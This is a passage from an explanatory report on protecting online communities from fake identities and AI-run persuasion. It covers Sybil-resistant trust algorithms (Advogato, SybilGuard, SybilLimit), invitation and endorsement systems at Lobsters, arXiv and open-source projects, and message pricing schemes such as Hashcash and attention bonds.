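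The servers passed on every signature that anyone attached to a key, and Neal explains that only a redesign could have prevented the attack. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor describes an earlier attack that put about 5,000 signatures on another developer's key, and says that tools for this kind of abuse had been available for years.

The attackers could make signatures effortlessly and the servers accepted them all, so the attack didn't depend on anyone believing them. A web of trust that accepts vouching from anyone needs a way to ignore most of it.

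### How Advogato limited the flow of trust

Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999, ignored vouching that did not trace back to a few chosen members, known as the seed. Members certified one another, and the site's software treated trust like water flowing out from the seed through pipes of limited size. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, describes the method:

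1. The software gives each member a capacity that depends on their distance from the seed. The seed gets 800, members one or two steps away get 200, members three steps away get 50, and so on.
2. Each member whom the flow reaches uses up one unit, which makes them an accepted member, and can pass the rest to people they have certified.
3. The software finds the pattern of flow that accepts the most members.

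Suppose an attacker creates a million accounts and gets three members with a capacity of 50 to certify some of them. Each of the three can pass on at most 49 units, so at most 147 of his accounts get in, and creating another million would gain him nothing. In general:

false accounts accepted ≤ sum of (capacity − 1) over the members who certified them

Ruderman found that an attacker can raise this limit by bringing members closer to the seed, which increases their capacity. In his example, the attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 outlying members with a capacity of 1 each. The formula appears to limit the attacker to 399 false accounts. But the first member has certified one of the attacker's accounts, and that account can certify the 400 outlying members. This brings them much nearer the seed, so each one's capacity rises to 25 and the limit rises to 9,999. In a blog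 post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman concludes that an attacker's gain can grow with the square of his effort. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links to them, avoids this problem because its limit depends on how highly the fooled pages ranked before the attack.

Advogato also had a simpler problem, which was that its members could certify an impostor. Someone opened an account called "rms" and claimed to be Richard Stallman, the leader of the free-software movement. By December 2004, 288 members had certified the fake account at the site's highest level, and the software accepted it. One of them was fairly sure it wasn't Stallman but wanted to honour him anyway. The algorithm worked as designed, but it was using bad information from members. Ruderman adds that the site used certifications to choose which diaries to show each reader, which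 gave members a reason to certify anyone who wrote an interesting one. A conversational agent could easily write such a diary.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

Advogato works only if everyone trusts the same seed. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) lets each member start from herself instead. The links in its network join people who know each other well, such as colleagues or relatives. A link from an honest member to a false identity is called an attack edge. An attacker can create any number of false identities and link them to one another, but he has to fool a real person for each attack edge. If he has only a few, they form a bottleneck between his false identities and everyone else.

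SybilGuard uses random routes through the network to exploit this bottleneck:

1. Each member's software sets up a fixed, random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. A route that reaches a woman from her sister might always leave through her dentist.
2. When the woman wants to check a stranger, her software follows a route of a set length from each of her links. The stranger's software does the same from his.
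3. She accepts him if enough of her routes cross one of his.

In a well-connected network of a million people, the routes need to be about 2,000 steps long. Two honest members' routes will then very probably cross, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. A false identity's route can cross an honest member's only by passing through an attack edge, unless one of the honest member's own routes strays through one. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that go through the same attack edge merge and follow the same path. They differ only in how many steps they have left, so one attack edge gives the attacker at most about 2,000 distinct routes among the honest members, and SybilGuard accepts only one identity for each route.

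Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, replaced each long route with thousands of short ones, typically of about ten steps, and compared only the last link that each route crosses. Let r be the number of routes per member, m the number of links between honest members, n the number of honest members and g the number of attack edges. Leaving out constants, the expected number of matches between the checker's routes and the attacker's is at most:

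r × (r × g × log n ÷ m)

The part in brackets is the chance that one of the checker's routes ends on a link that the attacker's routes also reach. She has r routes and so r chances of a match. SybilLimit sets r near the square root of m, so r × r cancels m and leaves g × log n. Another rule stops any one of her routes from accepting far more identities than the others, which limits the damage if a route passes through an attack edge.

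### The guarantee in a network of a million people

SybilLimit therefore accepts on the order of log n false identities per attack edge, while SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n × log n. If n is 1,000,000, its natural logarithm is about 13.8 and its square root is 1,000. On an artificial network of a million members, Yu and colleagues found rates of about 10 per attack edge for SybilLimit and 1,906 for SybilGuard. The table compares these rates with the formulas, ignoring constants.

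| False identities accepted | 100 attack edges | 1,000 attack edges |
|---|---|---|
| SybilLimit, formula | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| SybilLimit, simulated rate | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| SybilGuard, formula | 1.4 million | 14 million |
| SybilGuard, simulated rate | 191,000 | 1.9 million |

SybilGuard's guarantee holds only when the number of attack edges is well below √n ÷ log n (about 72 here), so its formula does not apply in either column. At the simulated rates, false identities outnumber honest members once the attacker has about 500 attack edges under SybilGuard, or about 100,000 under SybilLimit.

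No algorithm of this kind could do much better. Yu and colleagues proved that an attacker can always attach a few false identities to each person he fools without changing the property of the network that these methods rely on. The algorithm therefore cannot tell those identities from ordinary members with few friends.

The designers wanted to keep false identities in the minority, so that honest members could outvote them on questions such as which copy of a stored file is correct. For that purpose, 14,000 false identities among a million honest ones do little harm. But persuasion doesn't require a majority, and 14,000 accepted agents could each talk to thousands of people.

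### What the algorithms detect

The guarantees also assume that honest members form one well-connected group. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) examined SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar algorithms, and found that all four in effect rank members by how well connected they are to the person doing the checking. In an artificial network of two groups of 256 members, the algorithms ranked the checker's group first but disagreed about the order within it. They were detecting the checker's community, and a standard community-detection algorithm did about as well.

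Honest people outside that community can look like false identities. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that an algorithm ranks a random false identity below a random honest member, so guessing scores 0.5. When they rewired an artificial network to split its honest members into two groups, the accuracy of all four algorithms fell close to 0.5. Across eight real networks, the algorithms did worse where communities were more distinct, with a correlation of −0.81.

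In one of these tests, SybilLimit's guarantee offered almost no protection. The artificial network had 512 honest members, 256 false identities and 40 attack edges, and the guarantee allows about 40 × log 512, or roughly 250, false identities to be accepted. But that doesn't explain why accuracy fell as the groups separated, since the number of attack edges stayed the same.

Attackers can also choose whom to befriend. When the researchers placed the attack edges close to the checker on a network of 514 Facebook users, accuracy fell well below 0.5 and the algorithms ranked false identities above honest people.

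Yu and colleagues had found more encouraging results on three real networks, two of them with more than 900,000 members. SybilLimit worked well on these networks with routes of 10 to 15 steps. However, they had first removed everyone with fewer than five links, which probably excluded many newcomers, whom such an algorithm is especially likely to reject.

### Friend requests from automated accounts

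An attacker can get more attack edges when people readily link to strangers. In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested how readily people do this on Facebook in 2011, using 102 automated accounts. The accounts had attractive profile pictures and posted random quotations from the web. The experiment found that shared contacts made people less wary.

Of the strangers the accounts approached, 19.3 per cent accepted, compared with 59 per cent of those people's friends (or 54.6 per cent by another count in the paper). Strangers accepted accounts with female profiles 22.3 per cent of the time and those with male profiles 15.9 per cent of the time. Among people who had many friends in common with an account, the acceptance rate reached about 80 per cent.

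Popularity may explain part of the increase, because strangers with more friends were more likely to accept, and people with many friends are also more likely to be friends of friends. Even so, 331 people sent requests to the automated accounts themselves.

Facebook's defences blocked only 20 of the 102 accounts, and users had reported all 20 as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which more than 60 per cent of people accepted a request from a copy of an existing friend's profile, while about 20 per cent accepted one from an invented stranger.

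They concluded that links on a network like Facebook are useless for detecting false identities. But SybilGuard's designers had specified links of strong trust between people who know each other, not casual friendships like those in online chat rooms. The experiment therefore counts against using existing social networks as webs of trust, but it does not show how many people would vouch for a stranger if they understood what vouching meant.

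### Persuasion creates attack edges

SybilLimit's guarantee holds for each attack edge, and an attacker can get more attack edges by persuading more people:

false identities accepted ≈ people approached × share who agree to a link × identities accepted per link

Suppose an operator's agents approach 10,000 people and each link lets in ten false identities, as in the SybilLimit simulations. If people accept as readily as the strangers on Facebook did, the agents get 1,930 links and 19,300 false identities. If only one person in a hundred accepts, they still get 100 links and 1,000 false identities, and the operator can raise both numbers tenfold by approaching ten times as many people.

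The accounts in the 2011 experiment did not hold conversations, but today's agents can. The week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues suggests that agents can win more trust than people need to accept a friend request, though it did not test whether people would vouch for an agent.

Agents can also avoid creating the bottleneck that SybilGuard and SybilLimit depend on. These algorithms assume that an attacker builds one large cluster of false identities, which Ford compares to a film villain's plan. A more careful attacker would link each false identity to several honest people and to few or none of the others. This takes more attack edges per identity, which was an obstacle when each edge took human effort but may be less of one for AI-run accounts like those in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*.

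An attacker who takes over an account gains its links without persuading anyone. If the account's owner has 30 friends in the network, all 30 links become attack edges, which would let in about 300 false identities at SybilLimit's simulated rate.

### Making links harder to get

The most direct defence is to require people to meet in person before they can vouch for each other. In SybilGuard, friends exchange a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. An agent with a cloned voice might manage a phone call, but it can't attend a meeting. If each meeting took an hour, one person would need about half a working year to create 1,000 attack edges (links between fake and honest members). Under SybilLimit, fake members would need 100,000 attack edges to outnumber a million honest ones, which would take 50 people a full year.

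Ford discusses Encointer, which randomly assigns members to small meetings held in different places at the same time, so that nobody can attend two. An operator could still hire people to attend, and if members may miss half their meetings, each hired person can maintain two false identities. Sometimes a meeting will also consist only of the operator's identities, which can then confirm one another without anyone turning up. If he controls a tenth of all identities, this happens to about one in ten of his identities when people meet in pairs, but to only about one in a thousand when they meet in fours. Ford prefers large public events that give each person who attends one anonymous token, which would limit the number of identities but not show that their owners are honest.

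In the Facebook experiment, 86 per cent of the strangers who accepted requests did so within three days. A web of trust could instead wait a few months before counting a new link, which would give members more time to notice a false identity and complain. Yu and colleagues also suggest that each SybilGuard member keep to about 30 links, which reduces the harm if someone takes over her account. But neither measure limits the total number of links an attacker can collect, because he can get one each from a thousand people. Waiting would also hinder an agent less than an honest newcomer, who may need to be heard this week.

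Members could instead put down a deposit when they vouch for someone and lose it if the person turns out to be false. Ford objects that a deposit large enough to deter attackers would exclude people who can't afford it, while a small one would be a minor business expense for a rich attacker. The problem is worse under SybilLimit because one link can let in several false identities. If each link requires a $100 deposit and lets in ten, an attacker risks $10 per identity, while an honest newcomer who needs five links has to find $500 or friends willing to risk it for her.

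A reputation penalty doesn't require money. Ruderman reports a belief that Google lowered the ranking of sites that linked to known spam pages, which gave site owners a reason to be careful about what they linked to. But like RepuLink's penalties, this one works only after someone notices the deception.

A web of trust can also limit what members do after they join. Yu and colleagues point out that SybilLimit could give each accepted identity a message quota, which would restrain unwanted mail much as Ostra's credit limits do. If an attacker had 1,000 attack edges with ten identities per edge, and each identity could message five strangers a day, his agents could still write to 50,000 people a day. If requiring people to meet in person cut his attack edges to 100, his agents could write to 5,000 a day.

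## Do invite-only communities keep manipulators out, and whom do they exclude?

Many online communities rely on vouching without any trust algorithm. A newcomer can join, post or contribute only if an existing member sponsors them.

Some communities give each member only a few invitations. Suppose each member may invite two people a year, and newcomers must wait a year before inviting anyone. A manipulator who gets one account can have at most three after a year and nine after two, unless he obtains other members' invitations. The limit slows the admission of honest members just as much. Other communities publish who invited whom, or penalise members whose invitees misbehave. Some let anyone register and read, but require a sponsor before a newcomer may post or submit work.

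Communities sometimes decide that one sponsor is too few. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, required only one vouch for its contributor directory. Any vouched member could give it, and an emailed invitation counted. A later proposal would have required members to explain how the person they vouched for contributed to Mozilla, and to have received three vouches themselves before vouching for anyone. Blinkenshell, a small online community, raised its requirement from two vouches to three to curb abuse (*Vouch system changes*, 2014). It also dropped a two-point vouch for people a member knew in real life, which had given one friend a lot of power over who got in.

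### Lobsters' invitation tree

Lobsters, a discussion site about computing, publishes a tree of invitations that links each account to the one that invited it. According to *Lobste.rs*, a guide comparing the site with its larger rival Hacker News, each profile also shows who invited that member, and the site keeps a public log of moderators' actions.

Suppose a member invites a man she met at a conference, and he uses his account only to advertise his own software. Other members flag his posts, a moderator bans him, and the ban appears in the log. His profile shows that she invited him, so the moderator can check the other people she invited, and everyone he invited, for accounts that promote the same product. If he had invited ten accounts and each of those had invited ten more, all 111 accounts, including his own, would be on one branch of the invitation tree, whereas on an open site they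 might look unrelated.

The member who invited him can reportedly lose her account too if he causes trouble. But she may not notice the trouble in time to act. *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), a feature request on Lobsters, explains that inviters cannot easily tell whether they are choosing well, and suggests a page that shows their invitees' latest posts. Even with such a page, she would more easily spot an advertiser than an agent that argues politely for one side of every debate.

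The tree has not ended misuse. *now we have nothing, which is like progress* (2024), notes from a livestream of work on the site, lists "drive-by promotion" of software projects and ways to re-identify bad actors among its topics. It also mentions that the site's norms had improved.

Lobsters is small, which makes its record hard to interpret. The blogger artlu puts it at about 2,500 active users a month after more than 13 years. Its founder, Stein (2023), wrote that he was proud of the invitation tree but that the site had not grown into what he hoped. A persuader gains little from infiltrating such a small audience, so Lobsters may be relatively calm partly because of its size. Comparing it with an open site of similar size and subject would help separate the effect of invitations from the effect of size.

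### Invitations for sale

Members do not always know the people they invite. At least one Lobsters member has offered invitations on Hacker News to strangers he thought would contribute positively. People also sell invitations when a service is in demand. Sellers offered Gmail invitations on eBay in 2004, and invitations to the social network Bluesky in 2023. Most buyers were probably just curious, but a manipulator could have bought the same invitations.

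Trading invitations also makes an invitation tree less useful. An operator who buys one invitation from each of 50 members has accounts on 50 separate branches, and a moderator who bans one account can trace it only to the member who sold that invitation. If moderators also ban the sellers, members will probably charge more or stop selling. An operator can avoid paying by earning members' trust, as Jia Tan did with the maintainer of XZ Utils.

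### Endorsement at arXiv

arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, asks first-time submitters for an endorsement from an established author. The endorser should know the person or look at the paper, and check that it suits the subject, but does not have to verify that the paper is correct. arXiv keeps endorsers' names private, so readers cannot tell who let a bad author in, though arXiv can take away an endorser's right to endorse.

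Until recently, many newcomers could skip this step by using an email address from a reputable university or research institution. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that arXiv ended this exemption on 21 January 2026. Ralph Wijers, who chairs its editorial council, described a growing number of fraudulent submissions, a large fraction of them AI-generated. He said the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. *Math Endorsement* describes an automatic route for mathematicians who have an institutional address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted.

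Submissions kept rising after the change. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives arXiv's own figures of 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. These totals combine newcomers with established authors, who do not need a new endorsement to post in their usual field, so they do not show that endorsement failed. Boboris also describes a sharp increase in submissions per author. Screening newcomers cannot prevent that, because authors who joined years ago can now use AI to write more papers.

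In October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If the cap held, at least 21,000 people submitted papers, so a few prolific authors cannot account for the volume.

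Stricter rules also put more pressure on endorsers. Monperrus, a researcher, gets many requests from strangers, and generative AI has increased the number. He has set up his own test, which requires a stranger to have a verified LinkedIn profile, send a full draft and pass an AI review. This gives people without connections a chance they would not get from someone who endorses only friends. But the test relies on an identity check and a piece of writing, so a persuader who uses his real name and writes well could pass it.

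arXiv also penalises authors after they get in. CERN Courier (2026) reports that it suspends people for a year if their papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that do not exist. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, also described submitters who listed a large research collaboration as an author without telling the collaboration. That is much like forging an introduction, and an endorser who does not know the group may be impressed by it.

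### Vouching for programmers

Open-source projects face a similar flood. Outsiders propose changes to a project's code by submitting pull requests, which its maintainers merge or reject. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", or low-value AI-generated work. They found 1,786. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, and was 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of those accounted for 42 per cent of the total. The true number is higher, because many maintainers reject such work without labelling it.

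Mitchell Hashimoto writes in Vouch's description on Ecosyste.ms that he created the tool because the effort of understanding a project and writing a change used to filter out many unqualified people, and AI has removed that filter. Vouch can automatically close a pull request from anyone not on the project's list. A maintainer can add a newcomer by replying "vouch" to the newcomer's message reporting a problem or proposing a change. A newcomer can therefore get in without knowing anyone on the project, as long as the project leaves that channel open and a maintainer reads the message. Projects can instead block only people someone has denounced.

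Nobody appears to have measured how many bad contributions Vouch has prevented or how many good ones it has turned away. Its effects may also spread beyond the projects that use it. *Show HN*, by the programmer rosslazer, describes an index that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and gives more weight to vouches from popular projects. He plans to let projects use the resulting scores to approve contributors automatically, which could spread a mistaken vouch between projects that had not chosen to accept each other's lists.

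Other projects have restricted contributions further. PocketBase, a tool for building apps, temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators because of AI spam, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes maintainers who use AI extensively but refuse all outside code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators. It later added limits on outsiders, with exemptions for trusted contributors.

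The evidence from arXiv and open source is mostly about careless work. Someone who submits dozens of patches without reading them will probably give up when they need a sponsor for each project. A manipulator with a particular target has more reason to persist, and a conversational agent can be friendly and helpful to a potential sponsor for months.

### Hostile, unskilled or unconnected

A person who fails to find a sponsor may intend harm, may mean well but lack the skill, or may be capable but know nobody inside. The sponsor requirement excludes all three. It may even favour a hostile person who makes friends easily over a capable person who doesn't.

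In science, the unconnected include people who work outside universities. arXiv suggests that graduate students ask their thesis adviser for an endorsement, but independent researchers have no adviser. One of them complained to arXiv in January 2026 that its rules put independent researchers at a disadvantage. According to the researcher's *Open Letter* (2026), arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions" after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. This is one side's account, and it does not show how many capable people fail to find an endorser. arXiv does allow newcomers to write to authors they have never met, but not to many at once.

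Research on hiring suggests that sponsors overlook capable people even when they know them. For *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), Beaman, Keleher and Magruder ran a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi and asked applicants to refer someone for the job. Men who could refer anyone referred few women, although men asked to refer a woman were able to find qualified ones. Paying men more if their referral did well did not lead them to refer more women. If members of an online community choose in the same way, they will keep admitting people like themselves, even if no one intends to exclude others.

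Unskilled contributors are harder to judge, because many skilled ones started out that way. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes mentors who used to enjoy reviewing beginners' flawed work, because the mistakes showed where a beginner was confused and how to help. AI now hides those mistakes, so a mentor cannot easily tell a student who is trying to learn from someone who pasted in a machine's answer.

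Maintainers may therefore reject beginners by mistake. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that pull requests marked as slop may include poor work by inexperienced people. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases, said only that the work looked AI-generated in 117, and cited the author's profile in 82. One project's software treats a new account as a warning sign. Only 4.1 per cent of authors protested, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring, but a beginner who is wrongly rejected may leave without protesting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of surveyed contributors whose work was rejected felt discouraged.

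A project may not notice this loss for years. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports that casual contributors made up 49 per cent of contributors but only 1.7 per cent of code changes. A project that turned them all away would produce nearly as much code but might lose some of its future maintainers. Afroz and colleagues call this a "rigidity trap", in which a project protects its reviewers now but slowly runs out of people to replace them.

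*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, studied Wikipedia's shrinking number of active editors and concluded that the strict quality controls and automated tools Wikipedia adopted to cope with rapid growth had driven newcomers away. Wikipedia never required an invitation, so a community can lose newcomers through how it treats their first contributions, not only by requiring invitations.

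### When an open door keeps newcomers out

Defenders of gates argue that an open community can also fail newcomers if nobody has time to read their work. Afroz and colleagues examined more than two million pull requests and reports from 294 projects, and compared 2025 with predictions from the previous two years' trends. People who submitted exactly one pull request to a project were 18 per cent less likely than expected to have it merged, a fall from roughly 50 per cent to 41 per cent. For people who submitted more than one, the fall was only 3.5 per cent.

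This happened before Vouch or GitHub's new controls existed, so neither can have caused it. But the researchers could not observe who used AI. Newcomers' work may have got worse, or maintainers may have become more suspicious of good work by strangers.

Maintainers' accounts support the defenders. The researchers quote one who searches through "nonsensical" AI submissions for the handful from genuine new contributors, and another who complains that AI users take all the simple tasks that projects set aside for beginners. Some groups of volunteer mentors have taken a year off because of burnout. cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

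A simple example shows when a gate helps newcomers overall. Suppose a project's maintainers can review 40 contributions a week and capable newcomers send 30. If 270 worthless contributions also arrive and maintainers choose at random, each contribution has a 40 in 300 chance of a review, so about four capable newcomers get one. Now suppose the project requires a sponsor, which keeps out all the worthless work, and a third of the capable newcomers can find one. Ten of them get a review. As long as the maintainers can review everything that passes the gate, it helps when:

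share of capable newcomers who find a sponsor > reviews available ÷ contributions received

In this example the share has to exceed 13 per cent. With only 20 worthless contributions a week, it would have to exceed 80 per cent, and the project would do better to stay open.

The example overstates the benefit of gates in one respect, because it assumes that maintainers need as long to dismiss bad work as to review good work. Raskin and colleagues found that half the slop that maintainers and others rejected was closed within about six hours, often without comment. The example also includes only the number of newcomers, not who they are. The four chosen at random would resemble capable newcomers in general, while the ten with sponsors would be people who already had connections.

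Many practitioners prefer checking contributions to vetting contributors. In a survey of 229 practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, 73 per cent said they were likely to tighten automated tests and 67 per cent to make contributors show that they understood their submissions. Only 39 per cent said they were likely to require a verified identity or a trusted member's endorsement.

### Probation, reserved places and open applications

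Probation lets newcomers in but limits what they can do at first. Kilo Code, an AI programming tool, allows each contributor three open pull requests at a time, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. arXiv puts some authors on a form of probation when they return from suspension, and they typically have to submit three peer-reviewed papers before it lifts all restrictions. Probation suits unskilled or unconnected people because they can show what they can do without first finding a sponsor.

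A probation period for new members is weaker against a patient manipulator, who can behave well until it ends. If accounts are free and each is limited to three open pull requests, a manipulator can also open a hundred accounts and have 300 requests waiting at once. A community can reduce the damage by making members wait much longer for its most sensitive powers, such as publishing software or inviting others, than for ordinary posting.

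Reserved places address members' tendency to sponsor people like themselves. The Malawi experiment suggests that a specific request can work, since men found qualified women when asked to. A community could give members extra invitations only for people from another country or profession. It could also offer some places by lottery to people who know no members, but it would have to stop anyone from entering more than once. If 100 real people apply for ten places and one operator enters 9,900 false identities, the real applicants together would win an average of 0.1 places.

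An open application route lets strangers ask for admission themselves. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, asks contributors to discuss a large change and get approval before submitting it. The independent researcher who complained to arXiv proposed a provisional route, with arXiv holding a newcomer's paper until its own staff reviewed it. Data & Society, a research institute, has raised the idea of having people examine all first-time submissions. Any of these would help capable people without connections but would take reviewers' time, and arXiv's staff and moderators already received almost 9,000 support requests in September 2026.

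Afroz and colleagues suggest making it easy to apply for people who have taken an interest in the project and hard for those who apply everywhere. A maintainer might ask why a change is needed, which alternatives the applicant tried, and what they think of a reviewer's objection. Someone who has worked on the problem can answer in a few minutes. The researchers expect AI tools to become able to answer such questions too, and want future work to measure how quickly this happens.

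## Can strangers earn a hearing without an introduction?

A stranger with no sponsor or mutual friend can still give a recipient some reason to hear him out by spending computing time on his message, leaving a deposit, proving that he is a real person, or answering an assistant's questions. These demands are meant to be easy to meet for someone who writes to one person but impractical for someone who writes to a million.

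### What a message would have to cost

Sending a message pays when:

chance of success × gain from success > price of the message

Suppose a fraudster succeeds with one message in 1,000 and takes $1,000 each time. Each message earns him $1 on average, so the price has to exceed $1 to stop him. If AI triples his success rate, it has to exceed $3. The same sum applies to honest strangers, and many of them have less to gain. These figures are illustrations:

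| Sender | Chance of success | Gain from success | Most the sender would pay per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1.00 |
| Fraudster helped by AI | 0.3% | $1,000 | $3.00 |
| Investment fraudster | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50.00 |
| Political campaign | 0.5% | $50 | $0.25 |
| New charity | 2% | $40 | $0.80 |
| Local builder | 2% | $100 | $2.00 |
| Recruiter | 1% | $5,000 | $50.00 |

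A price just above $1 stops the ordinary fraudster and the charity. Raising it above $3 to keep up with AI also stops the builder. The investment fraudster will pay as much as the recruiter, because what a sender will pay depends on what he expects to gain, not on his honesty. A reader who wants to tell a journalist about a mistake earns nothing from it and might not pay even ten cents. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Personhood credentials* that paid subscriptions burden poorer users more and do not stop the most profitable abuse.

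Charging strangers to send messages, like the cost of an identity, hinders mass political persuasion more than fraud. If one person in ten replies to the campaign in the table and it persuades one in 20 of those who reply, a price of 26 cents per message would make its messages unprofitable.

### Postage paid in processing time

Computational postage charges the sender in computer time instead of money. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992, and the best-known version is Adam Back's Hashcash. It works as follows:

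1. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number of its own choosing.
2. It puts the result through a hash function, a calculation whose output nobody can predict without doing it.
3. If the output starts with enough zeros, the computer attaches the combination to the email as a stamp. Otherwise it tries another number.
4. The recipient's computer repeats the calculation once, and rejects a stamp that is old, already used or made out to someone else.

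If the output must start with k binary zeros, the sender needs about 2ᵏ attempts on average. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts, and each additional zero doubles that number. The recipient still needs only one calculation to check the stamp.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how long a stamp would have to take. People were then sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, and spammers about 47 billion more. Laurie and Clayton wanted to cut spam to 1 per cent of legitimate mail, and assumed that spammers had hijacked a million computers, roughly the number that one recent virus had infected:

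spam allowed = 1% × 25 billion = 250 million a day

spam per hijacked computer = 250 million ÷ 1 million = 250 a day

time per stamp = 86,400 seconds ÷ 250 ≈ 346 seconds

Excluding mailing lists, the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, which would take almost six hours to stamp at 346 seconds each. Among about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56 per cent sent more than four times the average. The hourly figures were worse, because many people switch their computers on just before they write, while a hijacked computer can make stamps all day. The stamping time would limit a computer to 11 emails an hour, which would have held up 13 per cent of customers.

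The result is not much better if spammers have to buy their own computers. Laurie and Clayton estimated that each stamp would then need to take 43 seconds to compute, which limits a computer to 2,000 emails a day. But spammers would buy machines that solve the puzzles up to four times faster than ordinary ones, so an honest sender with a slow computer could send only about 500 a day. Clayton had not changed his mind by 2018, when Horsfall's *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* quoted him as saying that such schemes would only ever freeze out spam with low profit margins.

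Computational postage is even less suited to stopping persuasive agents. A limit of 250 million messages a day would greatly relieve crowded inboxes but hardly restrict a persuader. The stamps are also cheap. Laurie and Clayton put the cost of running a computer at no more than $1 a day, so a 346-second stamp costs at most about 0.4 cents. A stamp would have to occupy a computer for at least a day to cost the $1 that would stop the fraudster in the table.

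Later proposals tried to require less computation from honest senders. Debin Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) assigns long computations to newcomers and anyone recently caught sending spam, and short ones to senders with a clean record. In his simulation, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds on each email and honest senders about 52. The scheme also worked when known senders did no computation and everyone else spent more than 400 seconds. An honest stranger could put up with that, since he would wait about seven minutes to send his first message and might never have to wait again.

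But Liu's scheme demands the harder proof of work only until a sender has a clean record, so it depends on filters to catch spam, and Liu assumed they would catch 99 per cent of it. An agent that writes polite, tailored emails could soon qualify for the easier proof of work, since filters like the German university's let nearly all such emails through. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring proof of work only for emails that a filter suspects, which has the same weakness.

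### A deposit that the recipient can keep

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond". The recipient names a price, and a stranger must deposit that amount before his first message reaches her. After reading the message, she keeps the money or returns it. She can also add him to her allowlist so he never has to pay again.

A deposit is informative because the recipient can keep it. The sender knows what is in the message before she does, and he risks more if he expects it to annoy her. His willingness to pay the deposit is therefore some evidence that he expects her to be glad he wrote. A fixed fee would show only that he valued the contact. If she returns the deposit, she gives up money she could have kept, so he can believe that she wants to hear more.

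The deposit can even do better than a filter that makes no mistakes. Suppose a student values a reply to a survey at $5, and answering would take $1 worth of the recipient's time. A perfect filter would block the survey because the recipient doesn't want it. If she answers and keeps a $2 deposit, the student is $3 better off and the recipient gains $1.

Loder and colleagues give several reasons why a recipient might not keep every deposit. She may want a good reputation with senders who can't afford to lose their money, or she may have to compete with other recipients for senders' attention. She may also expect to be the stranger herself next time. But Loder and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients would set the price too high, or pretend to be interested in a subject to collect deposits.

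For the sender, the expected cost is:

expected cost = deposit × chance that the recipient keeps it

Suppose recipients keep the deposit from 90 per cent of fraudsters and 5 per cent of honest strangers. A deposit of $1.12 is enough to stop the ordinary fraudster and costs an honest stranger about 6 cents on average. If AI triples the fraudster's success rate, the deposit has to rise to $3.34, but the honest stranger's expected cost rises to only 17 cents. The charity and the builder can both afford that, though a fixed price of $3 would have stopped them.

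These results depend on recipients recognising the fraudster. If his messages are so pleasant that only 2 per cent of recipients keep his deposit, the deposit has to exceed $150 to stop him. Honest strangers would then lose $7.50 on average, more than the fraudster, because recipients keep their deposits more often than his. Victims of slow scams would also return the deposit before discovering the fraud, as with Ostra's credits.

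Hijacked computers could cause trouble here too, as Lim (2008) argued in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*. If malicious software can spend its victim's money on deposits, the attacker risks none of his own. But the victim is more likely to notice missing money than a slightly slower computer, and a low account balance would limit the damage.

Loder and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Kraut and others in which email postage made senders more selective and led them to send fewer messages. Charging by use had more effect than a flat fee for access. But recipients did not take postage as a sign that a message was valuable, so they may need to learn what a deposit means before it earns a stranger much attention.

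Email deposits never became common. Soon after DKIM became a standard in 2007, Van Alstyne co-wrote a newspaper article saying that some small email companies offered sender bonds but the large ones had not broadly adopted them, according to Boston University's *Marshall VanAlstyne, BU Professor and RISCS Founding Member, Co-Authors Wall Street Journal Editorial*. The professional network LinkedIn has long run a similar system successfully. It sells credits for messaging strangers and refunds a credit if the recipient responds. But LinkedIn keeps the money if the recipient doesn't respond, so recipients gain nothing by ignoring a bad message, and refunding a credit for any response favours the senders who are best at getting responses.

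### Credentials that show a real person

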